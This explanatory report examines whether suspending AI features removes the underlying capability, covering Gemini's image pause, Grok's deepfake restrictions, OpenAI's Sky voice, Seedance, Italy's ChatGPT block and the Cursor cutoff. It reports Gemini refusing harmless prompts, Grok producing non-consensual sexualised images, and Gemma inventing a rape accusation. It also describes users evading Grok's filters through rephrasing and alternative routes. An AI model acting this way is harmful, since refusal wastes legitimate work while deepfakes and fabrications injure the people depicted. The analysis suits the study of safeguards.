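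Users could not make such pictures that day because OpenAI released text and image input but only text output. It said it still had to work on infrastructure, usability and safety before releasing the rest. OpenAI released image output on March 25, 2025, over ten months later, as Willison (2025) noted in *Introducing 4o Image Generation*. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI brings native image generation to ChatGPT* that the new generator replaced DALL·E as the default in ChatGPT. Until then, ChatGPT sent image requests to DALL·E, even though OpenAI already had a newer model that could generate images itself.

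OpenAI chose the samples, so they show that GPT-4o could produce such pictures but not how often it failed. The samples also do not establish that the copies of GPT-4o serving ChatGPT in 2024 had exactly the same weights as the model that made them. The version users received in 2025 was probably better, since OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) credits "aggressive post-training" (further training after the main run) for some of its skill. Still, the ability existed in some form long before the feature, and a ChatGPT user in the summer of 2024 could not have discovered it by asking for a picture.

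On the day of release, OpenAI's built-in image generator worked in both ChatGPT and Sora, OpenAI's video product, and OpenAI planned to add it to the API within weeks. DALL·E, an older generator, remained available through a dedicated version of ChatGPT. If OpenAI had switched off the new feature in ChatGPT a day later, users could still have made images with the same generator in Sora or with DALL·E.

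### Google's pause on pictures of people

Google suspended part of its Gemini chatbot's image generator in February 2024, after users found that it produced pictures of historical figures with the wrong race. Google had added image generation to the chatbot, then called Bard, three weeks earlier. On February 22, Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* that Google had paused the feature. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained the next day that the company had turned off only pictures of people.

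Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, identified two faults. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, which makes sense when someone asks for a picture of football players, but the tuning failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

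Raghavan did not say which part of the product Google had tuned, but it may have been the step that modifies users' prompts. Maginative's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images* reports that an observer named Gostev noticed Google explicitly adding different ethnicities when it modified a prompt. OpenAI had done something similar with DALL·E in 2022 for prompts such as "firefighter" that did not specify race or gender.

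If the rewriting caused the historical errors, Imagen 2 was drawing what the altered prompts asked for. Suppose a user asks for an eighteenth-century British king and the software adds an ethnicity that no such king had. An image model that follows the prompt well will produce the wrong picture, and a better image model will produce it more faithfully. The fault would then lie in the text between the user and the image model, and Google could have fixed it without touching Imagen 2. (Simply deleting the rewriting rule would have had a cost, because Gostev thought that Google used it to compensate for bias in the training data.)

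So the pause blocked much more than the faulty images. It also blocked pictures people had good reason to want, such as those showing people of different ethnicities, and harmless ones, such as someone walking a dog. It did nothing to fix Gemini's excessive refusals, since Gemini now refused every request for a picture of a person.

Imagen 2 stayed in service. Google's *New and better ways to create images with Imagen 2*, which had introduced the feature, listed the model as available in Bard, the experimental image tool ImageFX, Google's AI search product, and Vertex AI, its platform for business customers. Raghavan described the Gemini app as separate from Google's underlying models and its other products, and announced a pause only in Gemini. On April 9, with the pause still in force, Vahdat (2024) announced new functions for Imagen 2 on Vertex AI, including photo editing and short animations,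 in *Google Cloud announces updates to Gemini, Imagen, Gemma and MLOps*. He named Shutterstock and Rakuten as companies using the model at scale.

This shows that the same image model kept working elsewhere, but not that Vertex AI customers could make pictures of people that spring. Vahdat's announcement leaves open whether Google restricted such pictures there too. Google's later documentation shows how it could have done so. Google Cloud's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings* lists a setting that customers attach to a request to control whether Imagen may generate people of all ages or only adults, so the same weights can generate a picture of a child for one request but be blocked from doing so for another.

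Google released a successor, Imagen 3, on Vertex AI while Gemini still could not make pictures of people. Asked about the pause, the head of Google Cloud told reporters that Gemini and Imagen were different types of model, according to VentureBeat. In August 2024, six months after the pause began, Google announced that pictures of people would return to Gemini with Imagen 3, first for paying customers. NBC Los Angeles reported that the new generator would not support photorealistic pictures of identifiable people or any pictures of minors.

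Google eventually chose the stronger option and scheduled all Imagen models for shutdown on August 17, 2026, because it was replacing them rather than for safety reasons. *ย้ายข้อมูลจาก Imagen ไปยังโมเดล Gemini Nano Banana*, Google's Thai-language guide for developers, directs them to Gemini image models instead. The shutdown did not take image generation away from Google's customers, because Google had other models that could generate images.

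### The restrictions on Grok in January 2026

After Gemini made embarrassing mistakes, Google was able to turn off a whole category of pictures while it worked on the problem. With Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, users were deliberately making sexual deepfakes (realistic fake pictures of real people). The companies involved left the image generator running and restricted it in stages.

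The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), a report on a privacy investigation, distinguishes three ways to reach Grok. The @Grok account answers users in public threads on X (formerly Twitter). "Grok on X" is a chatbot within X, and other people can see the pictures it makes only if the user shares a link. "Standalone Grok" is a separate app and website. All three had used the image model Grok Imagine since July 2025. The Commissioner describes Grok as a combination of specialized models, which suggests that xAI could have stopped Grok Imagine and kept the chatbot online.

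Grok had been able to edit users' photos since about April 2025. Grok Imagine made the edits more convincing because it preserved the face in the original photo better than its predecessor did. This matters for victims who are not famous, because an image model has probably not learned what they look like. The uploaded photo supplies the likeness, and the model only has to preserve it.

On December 23 and 24, 2025, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's. The button sent users to the standalone website to make the edit. It put an ability the model already had beside every photo on X. Sexualized pictures of women and children soon flooded the network. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, tracked @Grok's pictures for 24 hours and counted about 6,700 an hour that were sexually suggestive or "nudifying". Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the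 choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, reports that the five other leading websites for sexualized deepfakes averaged 79 an hour.

xAI had not done a separate privacy assessment for @Grok. It told the Commissioner that none was necessary because the account was merely another means of access to existing services. That is correct as a description of the model's abilities, but a picture that appears in a public thread reaches everyone who reads the thread, often including the victim. There were really two hazards, making the picture and publishing it, and the first restriction dealt mainly with the second.

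On Friday, January 9 (January 8, according to the Commissioner), Grok began telling users on X that they needed a paid subscription to generate or edit pictures. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted that free users could still make pictures in the standalone app. Even on X, the limit stopped free users only when they addressed @Grok in public. According to TechSpot (2026), they could still edit pictures on X's desktop site, or by pressing and holding a picture in the mobile app.

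Paying subscribers could still generate images as before, unless a filter stopped them. Henry Ajder, a British deepfake expert, told Nolan that the change did not involve "any alignment or meaningful limitations to the model itself". Ashley St. Clair, a commentator whom users had targeted with such pictures, said many of the accounts responsible were already verified. The argument for the limit was that a company can identify paying customers more easily. Ajder doubted this because people can give false details and use temporary payment methods.

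X announced wider restrictions on January 14. It said it had stopped the @Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, even for paying users. It also said it would block all users of @Grok and Grok on X from generating such pictures in places where they are illegal. The wording TechSpot quoted did not mention the standalone product. xAI later told the Commissioner that it had applied its filters against sexualized deepfakes to @Grok on January 8 and to the other two products on January 14.

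| Access route | After January 9 | After January 14 |
|---|---|---|
| @Grok in public threads | Paying subscribers only | Paying subscribers only, with edits of real people into revealing clothing blocked |
| Editing pictures from X's website or app | Open to free users | Filters and local blocks, which testers could still get around |
| Standalone app and website | Open to free users | Filters, according to xAI, though testers still found explicit pictures |

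Problems with the new restrictions appeared immediately. According to TechSpot, the technology news site The Verge found that people in Britain with free accounts could still digitally undress real women in pictures through X's apps and websites, often just by rephrasing the request. PBS reported that the local blocks on X had not stopped the standalone Grok Imagine from generating explicit pictures.

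### What the tests of Grok measured

AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that investigates algorithms, collected 20,000 pictures that @Grok generated between December 25 and January 1. About half showed people in minimal attire, mostly women. In a sample from January 13 and 14, the share was below 10%, according to the nonprofit's *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026).

This is good evidence that what @Grok published changed. However, the second sample came from the day X announced its wider restrictions and the day before, so most of the fall probably came from two earlier measures, the subscription requirement and the filters that xAI says it added to @Grok on January 8. The figures can't separate their effects because both measures began at about the same time.

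A share also doesn't show how many such pictures were made. Suppose @Grok had made 1,000 pictures in an hour, 500 of them showing minimal attire, and then made only 200 an hour after the paywall, with 20 of that kind. The share would have fallen from 50% to 10%, a fifth of what it was, while the number would have fallen to a twenty-fifth. "Minimal attire" is also a rough measure of the hazard, because it includes pictures that nobody would object to, and a viewer can't tell from a picture whether the person in it agreed.

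Most importantly, the samples cover only one access route. AI Forensics, working with *Wired*, found that people could get far more explicit pictures from Grok's own website and app than from X, including full nudity and sexual acts. On January 19 the group examined 2,000 user conversations with Grok, and Euronews (2026) reported that an "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. These conversations show that the image model could still make the pictures and that users were getting them. They don't show that most people used Grok for this purpose, because outsiders can normally see what someone made in the standalone product only if the user shares its address, so the conversations are probably not a random sample.

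Six male and three female Reuters reporters in the US and Britain gave Grok fully clothed photos of themselves and one another, then asked it to put the people pictured into sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They invented stories in which the subject had not consented. Reuters published the results on February 3 in *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images*, and The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* gives the details.

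In the first round, from January 14 to 16, Grok produced sexualized pictures for 45 of 55 prompts. In 31 of those cases the reporters had warned that the subject was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the pictures to degrade the person. In the second round, on January 27 and 28, Grok complied with 29 of 43 prompts.

The success rate fell from 82% to 67%. Reuters could not determine whether xAI had changed the model or its policies, or whether the difference was random. Chance is a serious possibility with so few prompts. If the true rate had stayed the same and the prompts were independent, a gap this large would appear about one time in ten. The prompts weren't fully independent, since some were follow-up requests about the same photo.

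Reuters' test showed that the restrictions had not contained the hazard, since one success would have been enough and the reporters got 74. The test is a poor measure of how much sexual material ordinary users were making, because the reporters chose their prompts to test the restrictions. It also doesn't show whether Grok would have refused requests for full nudity or explicit sex acts, because the reporters didn't ask for either. The photos were of colleagues who had agreed to take part, but Grok had no way to detect that.

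Refusals were hard to interpret. Grok sometimes gave no response or a generic error, and sometimes returned pictures of different, apparently invented people. It described the request as inappropriate in only seven cases. An error might come from a filter, the model or an overloaded server, and each would imply something different about what the model can do.

The reporters also sent the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, all of which declined. This shows that a chatbot can reliably refuse these requests, but not that the rivals' image models were unable to make the pictures. OpenAI told Reuters that it had safeguards, which would be unnecessary if its model had no such ability.

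### What xAI has changed since

X Corp., the company that runs X, told the Privacy Commissioner in March 2026 that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The Commissioner objected that the company had not given the original total. xAI supplied no figures for the effect on standalone Grok. AI Forensics found a much larger drop, from half to under a tenth, in the share of @Grok's pictures that showed minimal attire. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because X Corp. was counting violations as it defines them.

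By the time the Commissioner published his findings in June, xAI had added more restrictions. It had improved its real-time monitoring and was better at detecting pictures of minors and requests to remove or alter clothing. People without a subscription could no longer generate pictures or videos in the Imagine section of the standalone product, and could make only a limited number in its chat section. xAI was also testing a system that would consider the context of a prompt, which might help because users had been disguising their requests with innocent-looking words.

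The Commissioner accepted that these safeguards were meant to reduce the risk but found that the companies had not shown that the safeguards worked. He had recommended suspending Grok Imagine on every product until they could do so. xAI and X Corp. replied that a suspension was not warranted. They agreed instead to provide quarterly reports and independent audits, according to BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*. The suspension would have covered all three of Grok's own access routes at once, which none of the January restrictions did when X or xAI introduced them.

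That same week, *Wired* found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) adds that guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating publicly. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that xAI removed the pictures *Wired* found. Those pictures are stronger evidence that Grok's website still hosted deepfakes than that Grok could still generate them, because a picture on the site in June could date from before the restrictions. The guides suggest that people were still making new ones, though a guide may stop working after the company's next update.

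There is no public sign that xAI has removed Grok Imagine's ability to make the images. The Commissioner's report lists filters, limits on access, and monitoring, but not retraining the model. Its phrase "new and improved technical safeguards" is vague and could cover some additional training. But the companies had a strong reason to mention any change to the model, because the Commissioner was asking for evidence that the problem would not return.

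X described its approach again in November 2026, after Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI and X. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that X said it had tightened Grok Imagine's safeguards, which are supposed to reject requests for explicit pictures of children or of real people. Such safeguards can work even if the model can still make the pictures, and X did not say that Grok Imagine had lost that ability.

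## Does withdrawing a voice feature remove the ability to imitate voices?

After a company withdraws a voice, the model can usually still imitate voices, because a named voice is often one setting of a model that can produce many others. Voice products come in two designs, similar to separate and built-in image generators. The designs differ in how easily the model can copy the voice of a person the company never chose.

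### Chained and single-model speech

ChatGPT's first voice feature, launched in September 2023, chained three models. One transcribed the user's speech, a language model wrote a reply, and a speech synthesizer read it aloud. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) calls this a "cascaded" system. The language model worked only with text, so it couldn't detect the user's tone of voice, laugh, or sing. The chain was also slow, with an average wait of 5.4 seconds with GPT-4, according to OpenAI's May 2024 announcement of GPT-4o.

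GPT-4o, which handles speech in the same network as text and images, cut the average wait for a reply to 320 milliseconds, about as long as a person takes to respond.

Whether a system can accidentally imitate a user's voice depends on the input to the model that produces the sound. The synthesizer at the end of the chain received only the written reply and a voice OpenAI had chosen, so it had no recording of the user to imitate. A single model that takes in the user's speech and produces the spoken reply can accidentally imitate the user's voice.

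OpenAI partly separated speech from reasoning again in July 2026 with GPT-Live, which listens and speaks at the same time but passes hard questions to a separate model. OpenAI could switch off GPT-Live without changing the model that answers those questions.

### One synthesizer, many voices

ChatGPT's first voices came from Voice Engine, a speech synthesizer that OpenAI developed in late 2022. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) explains that the model learned from recordings and their transcripts to predict the sounds a speaker would most probably make when reading a given text. The training data covered many voices, accents and speaking styles. To imitate a particular person, the trained model needs only a 15-second recording of that person and its transcript. It generates speech by diffusion, the method many image generators use.

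OpenAI does not retrain Voice Engine for each speaker. The model generates speech from text and a sample of the speaker's voice, and its weights stay the same when the sample changes. OpenAI made the six preset voices in its text-to-speech API from 15-second samples by professional actors. If OpenAI deleted one of those samples, it would lose that preset, but the model could still imitate anyone whose recording it received.

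Voice Engine can also imitate people other than the voice actors OpenAI cast. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) reports that doctors used it to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumor. The doctors took the sample from a video for a school project. ChatGPT's users could not supply a sample, so they could use the same synthesizer only with the voices OpenAI offered.

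### The withdrawal of Sky

Sky was one of five voices on that menu. OpenAI paused it on May 19, 2024, six days after presenting GPT-4o, because the actress Scarlett Johansson had complained that it sounded like her. Johansson had voiced an AI chatbot in the film *Her*.

*Scarlett Johansson said she was forced to hire legal counsel* (Gerut, 2024) reports Johansson's complaint about Sky, a ChatGPT voice. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked her in September 2023 to provide a voice for ChatGPT, and she had declined. When she heard OpenAI's demonstration the following May, she found the voice "eerily similar" to her own. She took a one-word post by Altman, "her", as a hint that the likeness was deliberate. After her lawyers sent two letters, OpenAI "reluctantly agreed", in her words, to take Sky down. *Statement from Scarlett Johansson* adds that she wanted to know exactly how OpenAI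 had created the voice.

OpenAI denies that Sky imitated Johansson. According to its *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024), the voice belongs to a different professional actress, whom the company won't name for privacy reasons. The casting team put out a call on May 10, 2023, and received over 400 submissions in less than a week. The five chosen actors recorded their voices in June and July. Altman first spoke to Johansson about the job on September 11, two weeks before the voices launched.

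If these dates are right, OpenAI recorded Sky before Johansson refused, so it didn't create the voice to replace her. But the dates come only from OpenAI, and they don't rule out that somebody preferred this actress because she sounded like Johansson.

OpenAI paused only "the use of Sky in our products" and kept the other four voices, Breeze, Cove, Ember and Juniper. Neither its post nor Altman's statement mentions any change to a model. By OpenAI's account, any resemblance came from the choice of actress, so there was nothing in the model to repair.

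After withdrawing Sky, OpenAI also still had a better tool for imitating Johansson. If OpenAI's account is true, Sky was an accurate copy of someone else's voice, whereas Voice Engine could presumably have imitated Johansson's more closely from 15 seconds of dialogue in one of her films. But OpenAI let only a small group of partners make custom voices, and they had agreed not to impersonate anyone without consent or legal right. This restriction did more to prevent imitation of Johansson than removing Sky did.

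Two months before the dispute, OpenAI had suggested a measure that fits her complaint better. It recommended that any broad release of synthetic voices include a "no-go voice list" to block new voices that sound too much like prominent people. OpenAI might have caught Sky if it had checked its own preset voices against such a list.

### How OpenAI kept GPT-4o to its preset voices

During testing, GPT-4o occasionally imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (August 2024) describes these cases as rare and unintentional.

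OpenAI couldn't simply remove the ability, because ChatGPT's own speech depended on it. In the training examples, the system prompt contained a sample of an approved voice, and the ideal reply continued in that voice. The model was supposed to copy this sample rather than the user's voice, which was also in its input. This kind of training changes which voice the model tends to adopt, but the model still needs the ability to match its voice to a sample.

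OpenAI therefore added a separate classifier that compares GPT-4o's voice with the chosen preset while the model is speaking and blocks the output if they don't match.

In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation from the preset voice (a recall of 1.0). About 4% of its alarms were false in English and about 5% in other languages (precision of 0.96 and 0.95). The tests included speech in other preset voices, clips in which the model had copied a voice from the prompt, and recordings of people.

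These figures measure the classifier's performance, not how often GPT-4o imitates someone's voice or how hard it is to make it do so. OpenAI also did not publish the number of samples tested, and perfect recall is weaker evidence when the test is small. If a classifier misses none of n independent samples, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, which is 1% for 300 samples.

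Precision is even harder to apply to ordinary conversations because it depends on how common deviations are. If half of the test clips were deviations, a precision of 0.96 would mean that the classifier wrongly flagged about 4% of the normal clips. If only one real conversation in a thousand contained a deviation, the same classifier would raise around 42 false alarms for each deviation it caught. OpenAI doesn't report what share of its test clips were deviations, but it does say that the safeguard disconnects more non-English conversations than necessary.

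The classifier would not have resolved Johansson's complaint, because it compares the output with OpenAI's approved voices. If Sky had been the chosen preset, the classifier would have allowed its output however closely the voice resembled Johansson's.

GPT-Live has nine preset voices in ChatGPT and safeguards against imitating real people. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports that testers tried the model without the surrounding filters and found it "policy-compliant by default" on voice cloning and impersonation. That is encouraging, but OpenAI gives no figures, and a model can comply because it refuses or because it can't do what the tester asks. Inability seems unlikely here, since OpenAI's guide to custom voices says developers can use GPT-Live with a voice made from a recording.

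### The voice that Seedance produced from a photograph

Seedance 2.0, a video model from TikTok's Chinese owner ByteDance, generates pictures and sound together, so the people in its videos can speak. In February 2026, Pan Tianhong, founder of the video channel MediaStorm, uploaded a photo of his face and got a video with a voice nearly identical to his own. According to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, he told viewers that he had supplied no recording or text and that "the AI still knew what voice belonged to that face". A list of preset voices would not have solved this problem.

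A face seems unlikely to contain enough information to reconstruct a voice so exactly. More likely, ByteDance's training data included some of Pan's many videos, and the model learned from them which voice goes with his face. Sixth Tone's *Viral Deepfake Demo Prompts ByteDance to Limit New AI Video Tool* reports that the model also recreated his office and a rear view of his body from a single photo, which fits this explanation. If it is right, Seedance could not have done the same for someone with no videos online, but one test on one well-known presenter isn't enough to confirm it.

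The restriction described in TechNode's *ByteDance suspends Seedance 2.0 feature that turns facial photos into personal voices* (2026) applied to pictures, although news reports like this one called ByteDance's response the suspension of a voice feature. On February 9, the operators of Jimeng, ByteDance's app for the model in China, announced that users could no longer use realistic photos or videos of people as references. CGTN likewise reports that ByteDance disabled such references and allowed videos of real people only after identity verification. Users who wanted a digital avatar of themselves now had to record their face and voice first.

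ByteDance had therefore blocked an input, and there is no sign that it changed the model. It officially launched Seedance 2.0 on February 12, three days after the announcement. In *Seedance 2.0 Official Launch* (2026), ByteDance still describes a single model for sound and video and praises how well it preserves a person's appearance and voice. Users could again use real portraits if they verified their identity or had legal authorization.

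In April, ByteDance Seed's technical paper *Seedance 2.0* (2026) gave the model's identifier as "doubao-seedance-2-0-260128". If the last six digits are a date, it is January 28, twelve days before the suspension. A company can replace the weights behind an identifier without renaming it, so this is only weak evidence that the weights predate the suspension. But neither ByteDance's launch post nor the news reports mention retraining, and three days would have been very little time for it.

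If Pan's voice is in the weights, his photo was only one way to produce it. A tester could check whether a drawing of him or his name in a text prompt also produces the voice. The launch version also accepted up to three audio clips as references, so someone might have tried uploading a recording of another person's voice. The announced restriction on photos and videos would not have stopped them. OpenAI could retire the Sky voice by removing a preset, but ByteDance had no preset for Pan's voice.

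### Voice imitation in late 2026

OpenAI declined to release Voice Engine widely in March 2024 because of the potential for misuse. By late 2026 several companies, including OpenAI, were offering voice imitation to customers.

Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS in September 2026. It can clone a voice from 30 seconds of audio after a consent check, according to *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them* (Constantin, 2026). *Gemini can now clone your voice and perform scripts like an actor* (Keverenge, 2026) notes that developers can use the model through Google's API. ElevenLabs, a synthetic speech company, released Eleven v4 a few days later. It needs only 10 seconds of audio, according to *Cette nouvelle IA n'a besoin que de 10 secondes* (Rakt, 2026), and *Introducing Eleven v4, our most emotive model* (Staniszewski and Dabkowski, 2026) advertises better cloning than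 before. xAI lets customers create up to 30 custom voices for free. Its guide, *Model Capabilities*, warns them to turn off fans and notifications because the model will also clone background noise.

To copy a voice, OpenAI asks for two recordings, one of the speaker reading a set consent phrase and one for the model to try to replicate, according to the company's *Text to speech* guide. Only eligible customers can use this service. The consent phrase is an obstacle for someone who has only a stolen clip, as long as OpenAI checks that both recordings come from the same person. It might not stop someone who first clones the voice elsewhere and has the clone read the phrase. Downloadable speech models such as Microsoft's VibeVoice can run on a user's own machine, where no company can require consent.

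Any customer of OpenAI's API can also create a voice for GPT-Live from a written description, without a recording or consent phrase. This could lead to smaller disputes like the one over Sky. A customer who asks for a warm, slightly husky American woman's voice may get one that reminds people of a famous actress, whether or not the customer had her in mind.

Withdrawing a single voice can stop people from hearing it in that company's product. That had some value for Johansson, who had refused to be the voice of ChatGPT and then heard one that her friends mistook for hers. But it doesn't stop a fraudster from imitating her on the phone to her relatives, because he can use a recording of her and another company's synthesizer. OpenAI seems to have understood this. In its post about holding back Voice Engine, it also called for an end to voice authentication for bank accounts, whether or not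 it ever released the model widely.

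## Can people still reach the model by another route?

People can usually still reach a model after its maker suspends a feature, because makers offer most models in several ways and rarely close them all at once. When X first restricted the @Grok account, for example, free users could still use Grok's standalone app. A company can take down its own website within hours, but it can't delete copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

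### Who can close each route

| Access route | Who can close it | How fast | What the maker can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker's other apps | The maker | Within hours | Accounts and conversations |
| The maker's API | The maker | Within hours, though business customers expect notice | Requests and the paying customer, but often not the person typing |
| Cloud companies that resell the model | The cloud company, or the maker through its contract | As fast as the contract allows | Whatever the cloud company shares |
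| Wrappers | The wrapper's owner, or the maker by refusing its requests | Days to months | Requests that arrive under the wrapper's name |
| Downloaded copies | Whoever holds each copy | Never, for all the copies together | Nothing |

A cloud company that resells a model may run the weights on its own machines, and the maker may then need that company's cooperation to change anything. A wrapper's developer can also buy access from a cloud company instead of from the maker, which puts two contracts between the maker and the people using the model.

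Makers close the routes to a model at different times, even when nothing has gone wrong. OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in 2025 but kept it in the API until October 23, 2026, so its absence from ChatGPT's menu didn't mean the model was gone.

When people reach a model through a hosted service, its maker can also act against individual users. *'Reverse Engineer Anything'* (Koebler, 2026) describes people who used AI coding assistants to take apart the software in their own gadgets, for instance to remove ads from a smart TV. One person who had used OpenAI's Codex on Samsung televisions reported that OpenAI had banned the account for "cyber abuse". An OpenAI engineer replied that such blocks were mostly accidental and that the company was fixing them. OpenAI could evidently detect this kind of work but had trouble telling hobbyists from criminals. If the same people had used a downloaded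 model, its maker would have had no record of their activity to examine.

### Italy's block of ChatGPT in 2023

On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, announced an order against ChatGPT. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the order temporarily limited what OpenAI could do with data about people in Italy through ChatGPT services. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT for users there.

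OpenAI's models remained available in Italy through other products after the company blocked ChatGPT there. In *ChatGPT disabled for users in Italy* (2023), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, an Italian user reported that the API and Microsoft's Bing were still running. The software developer ndurner wrote that a colleague had tested a Siri shortcut that sent requests to GPT through the API, and it still worked. Bing's chatbot used an early version of GPT-4, but it was Microsoft's product, so OpenAI's block on ChatGPT didn't affect it.

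The press and other users quickly pointed people to these routes. On April 1, Business24 (2023) published a list of free alternatives that included Bing and ChatSonic, a wrapper that was advertised as similar to ChatGPT and used the same GPT-3 model. Two days later, Antonio (2023) wrote to an Italian mailing list suggesting Poe, a service that offered ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude.

New wrappers appeared as well. The best known was PizzaGPT, an Italian chatbot that sent its users' messages to OpenAI's models. It was created after the block, according to The AI Report, a directory of AI products. Two other developers wrote on HackerNoon that they had built an open-source substitute as a side project over the Easter holidays, using code that was already public. They wanted Italians to have access without a VPN, a service that makes a user appear to be in another country. They could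 restore access that quickly because OpenAI's API was open, so they didn't have to repeat the years of training behind its models.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, tried to measure how long the block held people back. They used public GitHub records to compare how often about 1,800 programmers in Italy and about 6,400 in Austria and France published a release, meaning a finished version of some software. On the first two working days of the block, the daily chance of a release among Italian programmers who listed an employer or other organization fell by 1.2 percentage points, or half its usual level of about 2.4%. They found no significant effect over the next three working days they examined.

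Searches for VPNs followed a similar course. On the first working day, Italian interest in the topic on Google was 0.52 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than the researchers expected based on the rest of the EU, and the effect faded over three days. More Italians also used Tor, a network for anonymous communication, through bridges, which are unlisted entry points that are harder for firewalls to identify. Their number was about 9% higher over the week, while the number using Tor's ordinary entry points barely changed. Kreitmeir and Raschky conclude that programmers lost two days finding a way around the block and then went back to work.

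The two-day fall is reasonably well supported, but the recovery is less certain. The estimate for the later days is compatible with anything from a fall of about 1.1 points to a rise of about 0.5, so some of the loss may have persisted. Total activity on GitHub didn't measurably change even at the start, and neither did releases by programmers who listed no organization. The study also can't distinguish people who reached ChatGPT itself through a VPN from people who switched to Bing or a wrapper, but any of these routes would mean the model stayed within reach.

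Whether the other routes defeated the purpose of the block depends on which of the Garante's concerns we consider. One was that ChatGPT did not check ages, so children could receive unsuitable answers. A child could get much the same answers from a wrapper, unless the wrapper checked ages. Another was that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models, but blocking a website could not undo past training.

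A third concern was the safety of users' data, since a fault on March 20 had exposed some conversations and payment details. The wrappers may have made this risk slightly worse, because messages sent through PizzaGPT still went to OpenAI, so users had to trust two companies instead of one. According to a directory entry, PizzaGPT does not store data, but that promise can cover only PizzaGPT's own machines.

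ChatGPT returned to Italy on April 28, after OpenAI had met the regulator's conditions, Fortune (2023) reported. The regulator had set a deadline of April 30, according to Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023). The four-week block reduced exposure to OpenAI's models in Italy for a few days, perhaps longer for people who did not know about APIs or VPNs, but it did not contain any hazard that came from the models' answers.

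### Cutting off another company's product

OpenAI could have stopped PizzaGPT at any time by refusing its requests. A wrapper stops working when the model's maker blocks it, unless it can switch to another supplier. Cutting off a large customer with a contract takes longer.

Cursor is a code editor with AI built in, and for nearly four years it offered OpenAI's models alongside others. SpaceX, which also owns xAI, acquired Cursor in 2026. On August 28, OpenAI notified SpaceX that it intended to end the contract and proposed November 12 as the shutoff date. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says the company decided this because it could not be confident SpaceX would follow its terms of service, given that Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. OpenAI could cancel only because its agreement with Cursor allowed it to do so for a limited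 time after Cursor changed owners.

OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract permitted, 76 days, and described this as a courtesy to developers. It said Cursor would not receive any future models under the agreement, including Astra, which was about to launch. Withholding a new model from a wrapper is much easier than withdrawing an old one, because no customer has yet built anything that depends on the new one.

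Developers could still use OpenAI's models inside Cursor even after a complete cutoff. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) explains that a developer can enter a personal API key, which Cursor then uses to send chat and agent requests to OpenAI. The key does not work for Cursor's autocomplete, background agents or several other functions, and the developer must pay OpenAI separately. Developers can also install OpenAI's own Codex extension in the editor.

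The same developers can still send the same requests to the same model with personal keys, and this route suits OpenAI's stated purpose quite well. Under the contract, OpenAI had to rely on Cursor's owner to keep its terms. With a personal key, each developer is OpenAI's own customer, and OpenAI can cut off one who breaks the rules without affecting the rest. If the worry is an untrustworthy intermediary, removing the intermediary helps.

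No one has publicly confirmed that the shutoff went ahead as planned on November 12. OpenAI had called the date "proposed", and Cursor could have ended access earlier. In late August, Cursor co-founder Michael Truell said the company was talking with OpenAI to resolve the matter, according to Euronext. The notice is good evidence that a maker can close a wrapper, but not that OpenAI did so that day.

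Anthropic moved much faster in 2025 against Windsurf, a similar coding product. Particle.news' *Anthropic Cuts Windsurf's Claude Access Following OpenAI Acquisition Reports* says that Anthropic gave Windsurf less than five days' notice before ending its direct access to Claude 3 models, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf. Anthropic said it needed its limited computing capacity for lasting partnerships. Here too, users with their own keys could keep using the models. Contracts, paying customers and competition clearly affect how quickly a maker will close a route that it technically controls. Neither company was responding to an injury or an attack, though, and a maker facing one might well act within hours.

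### Gemma after Senator Blackburn's complaint

Google's Gemma is a family of small models that developers can build into their own products. In the fall of 2025, people could use it in at least three ways: chatting with it in AI Studio (Google's website for developers), sending it requests through an API, or running the published weights on their own machines.

That fall, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee complained to Google's chief executive that Gemma had produced a false story about a crime. When asked whether she had been accused of rape, the model described an incident involving a state trooper during a 1987 campaign for the state senate. It linked to supposed news articles, but the links led to error pages or unrelated stories, and Blackburn actually ran in 1998. *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio* (2025), published by Blackburn's office, reproduces a news report with these details.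 Blackburn called the answer defamation rather than a harmless mistake.

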